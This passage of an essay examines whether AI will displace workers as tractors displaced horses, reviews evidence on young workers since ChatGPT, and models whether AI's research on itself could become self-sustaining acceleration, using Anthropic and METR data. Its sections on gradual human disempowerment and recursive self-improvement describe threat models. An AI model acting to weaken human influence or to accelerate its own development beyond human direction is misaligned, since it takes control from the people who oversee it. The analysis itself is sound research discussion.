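Teller jobs survived the cash machine, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of American tellers fell by more than a third as customers moved their banking to computers and phones. The cash machine had taken over one task inside the branch, whereas online banking gave people less reason to visit it.

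### Horses and Leontief's comparison

The number of horses and mules on American farms roughly tripled between 1870 and its peak of about 26 million around 1915, partly because wagons had to deliver the goods that railways brought to stations. By 1960 it had fallen to about 3 million. Spinning machines likewise raised demand for weavers, and cash machines for tellers. When a technology speeds up one stage of the work, it can raise demand for whoever does the next stage, until another machine takes that over too. Rising employment is therefore weak evidence that a trade, including radiology today, is safe. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, demand for code review rose and machines then took over the work within a year.

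In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics, expected that people would become less important in production, as horses had when tractors replaced them.

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) observed that output per horse on American farms rose and output per tractor fell, even as horses were becoming steadily worse value than tractors. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tons of grain with 100 horses and 10 tractors, and later harvests the same amount with 50 horses and 20 tractors. Output per horse has doubled from 10 tons to 20, and output per tractor has halved from 100 to 50. Similarly, if a law firm replaces half of its junior staff with AI, output per remaining lawyer will rise, but that won't show that the remaining lawyers' jobs are secure.

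Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote, and that they often want other people to serve, teach or entertain them. David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable, as happened with selling when machines took over much of bank tellers' cash handling. Both replies are sound, but owning machines and voting protect people's income without protecting their work, and Autor's argument depends on some tasks remaining for people to do.

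Another reply relies on comparative advantage. Suppose AI is better than people at every task, but computing power is scarce. The computing power will then go to the tasks where it is worth most, and people will do the rest. This guarantees people some work, but not enough pay to live on. If running an AI system for a task that takes a person an hour costs $2, few employers will pay a person much more than $2 to do it. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same point about horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

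### Why people recovered and horses did not

The main difference between the operators and the horses is that employers found new tasks for people. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this process, and Allen applies their model to the weavers. In the model, inventors can either make a machine for an existing task or develop a new, more complex task that only people can do. Automation lowers wages, which makes it more profitable to develop new tasks for people. In many circumstances, this stabilises employment and pay. Farmers had no such reason to invent tasks for displaced horses, because horses could learn so little.

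New tasks have been common. *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor and three colleagues, estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs in categories that did not exist in 1940. But the model in which new tasks make up for automated ones assumes that people do each new task first and keep it for some time. If AI can learn a new task as soon as someone invents it, new tasks will not make up for the work people lose.

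How long people keep each task matters as much as how many new ones appear. In the long run

H = n × L

where H is the number of tasks that people do, n is the number of new tasks that appear each year and L is the average number of years before machines take a task over. With four new tasks a year and 25 years for each, people would have 100 tasks. If machines took over after five years, they would have only 20, and the economy would have to invent tasks five times as fast to restore the old number. Retraining would also pay much less, because someone who spent two years learning a task would have three years left to use it.

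The formula treats all tasks as equal, but one long-lasting task, such as caring for the old, could employ millions. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. Wages can keep rising if some tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they eventually collapse if none do. So people who disagree about whether machines will replace workers as they replaced horses mostly disagree about L.

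People have some initial advantage over AI at new tasks, because there are few records for a system to learn from. Nobody yet knows whether that advantage will last for months or years.

### What has happened to young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence so far is about people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

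The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall, and experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more workers. Base pay changed little, unlike the pay of the weavers, whose employers paid by the piece and could cut the rate at once.

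This is almost the reverse of what happened to telephone operators, among whom established workers lost the most and newcomers found other work. So far, experienced workers have kept their jobs, while newcomers have struggled to get hired. Many of these newcomers have found other jobs, but not all. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by about 2%, while it rose in every older group.

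Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Remote work is another possible cause, since many exposed jobs can be done from home and beginners may be harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both ideas by comparing occupations that were alike in these respects. The next table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

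| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

As the study measures them, interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains a little. Education explains the most. After adjusting for all three, the estimate of the remaining gap is too uncertain to rule out zero. Education could be a separate cause if employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI itself could have reduced demand for graduates, because language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect.

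Timing is another problem. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, notes that other researchers found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out late that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause. In the payroll records, exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged around the pandemic. Exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022, but the gap has since widened well beyond that. The payroll sample includes few very small firms and shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

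The strongest evidence that AI played some part in the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group but did not fall consistently in the second. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously explain that difference.

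A Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Using chatbots had an average effect close to zero on both, and they could rule out all but very small effects. Both studies could be right, because an average across people who already have jobs would reveal little about people whom employers never hired. The Danish records also end before the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

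### Would institutions still serve people they did not need?

In April 1919 telephone operators in New England went on strike, cut off most of the region's service and won higher pay within a week. Once callers could dial for themselves, operators had much less leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies, arguing that firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could fill most of these roles, institutions could neglect people without harming themselves.

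The paper describes a slow process that could happen without AI rebelling. A firm that keeps people in jobs AI could do more cheaply loses business to firms that use AI. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxes from AI-run companies, and those companies gain more influence over the law. Officials who use AI to police protests depend less on police officers, who might refuse an order. Each step may look sensible to the people taking it, but it makes the next one harder to resist.

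In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the world wars increased taxes on the wealthy far more than countries that did not. They argue that governments that asked ordinary people to fight had to offer something fair in return.

Oil states are a closer comparison, because a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. If Haber and Menaldo are right, no longer needing people's labour does not by itself make a government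 neglect them, especially where their rights are already secure.

Critics of the disempowerment argument also point out that people have sources of power besides their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. People could own shares in AI companies, and AI systems loyal to their users could warn them when an institution stopped serving their interests. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire. Votes and property also give people power only while courts and police uphold them, and AI could come to do much of that work.

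The argument is persuasive about the danger but does little to establish how likely it is. It holds only if AI replaces people in most roles, including those that give them influence over the state, before they use their remaining power to secure their position. Slow adoption would give voters more time to act, but it could also make each loss small enough to ignore.

### Evidence that would separate the two outcomes

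Researchers could learn most by following people instead of jobs, as the telephone study did. Payroll records show that firms hired fewer young programmers, but not what happened to the people they did not hire. Tax and education records could show whether people who graduated in exposed subjects in 2023 had found other work by 2028, and what it paid. If they earned about as much as earlier graduates, the outcome would resemble that of young women after the switch to dial telephones. If many were still out of work or earning much less, and so were many later graduates, new tasks would not be arriving fast enough.

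Statisticians could also measure L by listing tasks that first appeared in job advertisements after 2022, such as checking the work of AI agents, and recording when employers began giving each one to AI. If L were typically ten years or more, people would have time to train and build careers. If it kept falling until it was shorter than the time it takes to train someone, people would be closer to the horses' position, even if total employment were still rising.

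In trades that pay by the piece, such as freelance translation and illustration, falling pay would be an earlier warning than falling employment. For institutions, the most useful cases would be governments whose revenue shifts heavily from wages to AI companies. If their spending on schools and health care did not fall after the shift, voters would have kept their influence without being needed as workers.

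## Whether AI's part in its own development breaks the comparison

How long people keep a new task depends partly on how fast AI improves, and AI systems now do some of the research that improves them. Many who expect AI to break the historical pattern do so mainly for this reason, though technologies have long helped to improve themselves.

### Tools that made better tools

Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut accurate screws. A screw also guides the lathe's own cutting tool, so better screws made better lathes, which cut even better screws. Engineers also use computer chips to design better chips. They drew the first microprocessors largely by hand in the early 1970s, but nobody could lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip without software running on earlier chips.

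Neither feedback loop led to runaway progress. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The later researchers had far better computers, but the doublings stayed regular only because the industry kept adding researchers.

A lathe or a design program makes an engineer more productive, but the number of engineers still depends on how many people firms can train and pay. An AI system that could do research by itself would differ in kind from these tools, because it would add to the number of researchers, and a company could get more of them by buying chips.

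People call this "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what the term covers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask more narrowly whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. They call such continued speeding up *self-sustaining acceleration*. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people apply the older term to any feedback from AI models to better models, while others reserve it for research without human help. The broader definition would also cover Maudslay's lathe if it were extended to other machines.

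### When feedback becomes acceleration

Economists often describe the growth of a technology with the equation

dA/dt = R^λ A^φ

where A is the level of the technology, R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how past progress affects new progress. For AI, A can stand for the efficiency of the algorithms. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

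R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is below 1, growth slows as A rises unless research effort rises too. Ideas get harder to find in this sense, and Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors.

Now suppose AI does the research, so that R grows in proportion to A. With R equal to A, for simplicity, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(λ + φ)

and the growth rate is A^(λ + φ − 1). Progress therefore speeds up if λ + φ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the next table φ is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

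| Research effort | λ + φ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | | 23 years | 75 years |
| Grows with A, λ = 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| Grows with A, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| Grows with A, λ = 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the last row, A would become infinite in under eight years, like the world economy in Roodman's model, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. The second row is just as important because it shows that a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. AI research in that row is below the threshold and progress keeps slowing, but ten doublings take 20 years instead of 75.

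### Computers, experiments and time

Researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour, which grows with A, and on a fixed stock E of computers for experiments:

R = A^0.5 × E^0.5

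Research effort then rises only with the square root of A, and the condition for acceleration becomes 0.5λ + φ > 1. With λ at 0.7 and φ at 0.5, the sum is 0.85, so the case that accelerated in the table now slows down. For it to accelerate, AI labour would have to count for more than 71% of research effort. If AI labour could not replace experiments at all, research effort would stop growing once the computers were fully used. Economists have tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

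Time can be a fixed input too. If each generation of models takes at least two months to train and doubles A, ten doublings take at least 20 months, no matter how clever the researchers are. That rules out infinite growth, but growth would still be extremely fast.

In practice computing power is growing. The world's stock of AI chips has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models earn money that companies can spend on more chips. This second loop is slower than the first because chips and power stations take time to build, but it could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not. The second loop may also be necessary, because many past improvements in algorithms helped large models more than small ones, so a company that stopped adding computers might get little from its new ideas.

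### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how close AI is to the threshold. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, which implies that λ roughly equals 1 − φ. Progress then accelerates only if doubling A at least doubles research effort.

Doubling the efficiency of algorithms is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For research effort to double as well, each point has to add about 15% to it. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit to engineers was still unclear, from Claude Opus 4.8:

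ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9% per point

At that rate, doubling A would raise research effort by only about half, so the loop could not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further from sustaining itself. But they also think each point adds more than it used to.

This conclusion is more fragile than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, but the METR note also cites a 2026 estimate of a tenfold increase. With that figure and the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below 9%. But if Claude had made staff only twice as productive, each point would add about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Published estimates therefore allow both answers, and the two economists say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

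### What the companies report

Most evidence about how much research AI does comes from companies that sell AI models. They gain customers and investors if the models look capable, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Anthropic has also campaigned for slower development, and alarming figures help that cause.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades research tasks from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. By August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude study how staff did them, and had a separate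 Claude model assign the grades, so Claude models helped assess Claude's own contribution.

A share of tasks is also hard to convert into speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

Claude helps with most of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger. But people still slow it down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of session time waiting for someone to respond.

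OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A chart from an OpenAI report, which Willison (2026) reproduced, shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. Researchers clearly find the agents useful, but the chart does not measure how much faster they made discoveries.

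Outside studies have had mixed results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examined four attempts to have AI do research by itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. But four attempts are a very small sample, and Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with people's.

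Results also differ widely between two tests of making AI training faster. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed of some training code in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast. The other test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After 82 successive improvements had cut the training time 33-fold, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, and AI agents had made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. Agents seem to do very well while easy improvements remain and much less well once people have found them, which corresponds to a low φ in the equation.

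### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. This time, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models.

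METR estimates that those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

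The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

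Readers also have to take a good deal on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models. Cunningham works at METR, so it is not wholly separate from the economists' calculation either.

METR's work exposes a weakness in that calculation. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Surveys of this kind therefore measure research effort poorly, and the 9% figure depends on one.

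A doubled pace does not by itself show that Anthropic is above the threshold. With λ at 0.5, a fourfold rise in research effort doubles the growth rate at once, whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Anthropic was also adding staff and computers, but the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds both fixed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the loop will keep strengthening, which one year of data cannot establish.

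### Limits outside the loop

Narayanan and Kapoor think the loop matters less than either side of this calculation implies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that outside limits apply to building AI as well as using it, and conclude that the loop would not lead to superintelligence. In 2025 they also thought that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and might be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. METR's findings make "nowhere close" harder to defend, although people still direct the research.

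Their argument is weaker for building AI than for deploying it. Electricity, chips and planning permission limit what a company can build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

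On deployment, the economists' model partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The loop requires AI to improve only at AI research, much of which consists of tasks whose results a computer can check. AI might also improve at mathematics and programming while lagging in medicine and law. Progress could also come in a short spurt. If training consists of two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves but cannot fall further until AI improves the other process.

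Much of the comparison with electricity would therefore still hold if the loop worked, because a hospital would still need approvals and new procedures. The loop would do more damage to forecasts that extend past trends in what AI can do. People would also have less time to earn a living from each new task before AI learned it, especially in software.

### Measurements that would show the loop closing

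The most direct test would be for a company to give some research teams a new AI model and leave similar teams with the old one, with the same staff and computing power for both. If the new model was one index point better and raised research output by well over 15%, the loop would probably be above the threshold. The trial would have to last for months, because a model that speeds up coding may just leave researchers waiting on experiments instead.

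Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An easier step would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little without more computers, adding AI researchers would add little too.

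Anthropic's index would be more informative when read alongside METR's measure of pace. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research by late 2027 but the company's models were still improving at 1.9 times the old rate, something other than research labour would be holding progress back. If the models were improving at four times the old rate while the company's staff and computing power grew more slowly than before, the loop would probably be sustaining itself.
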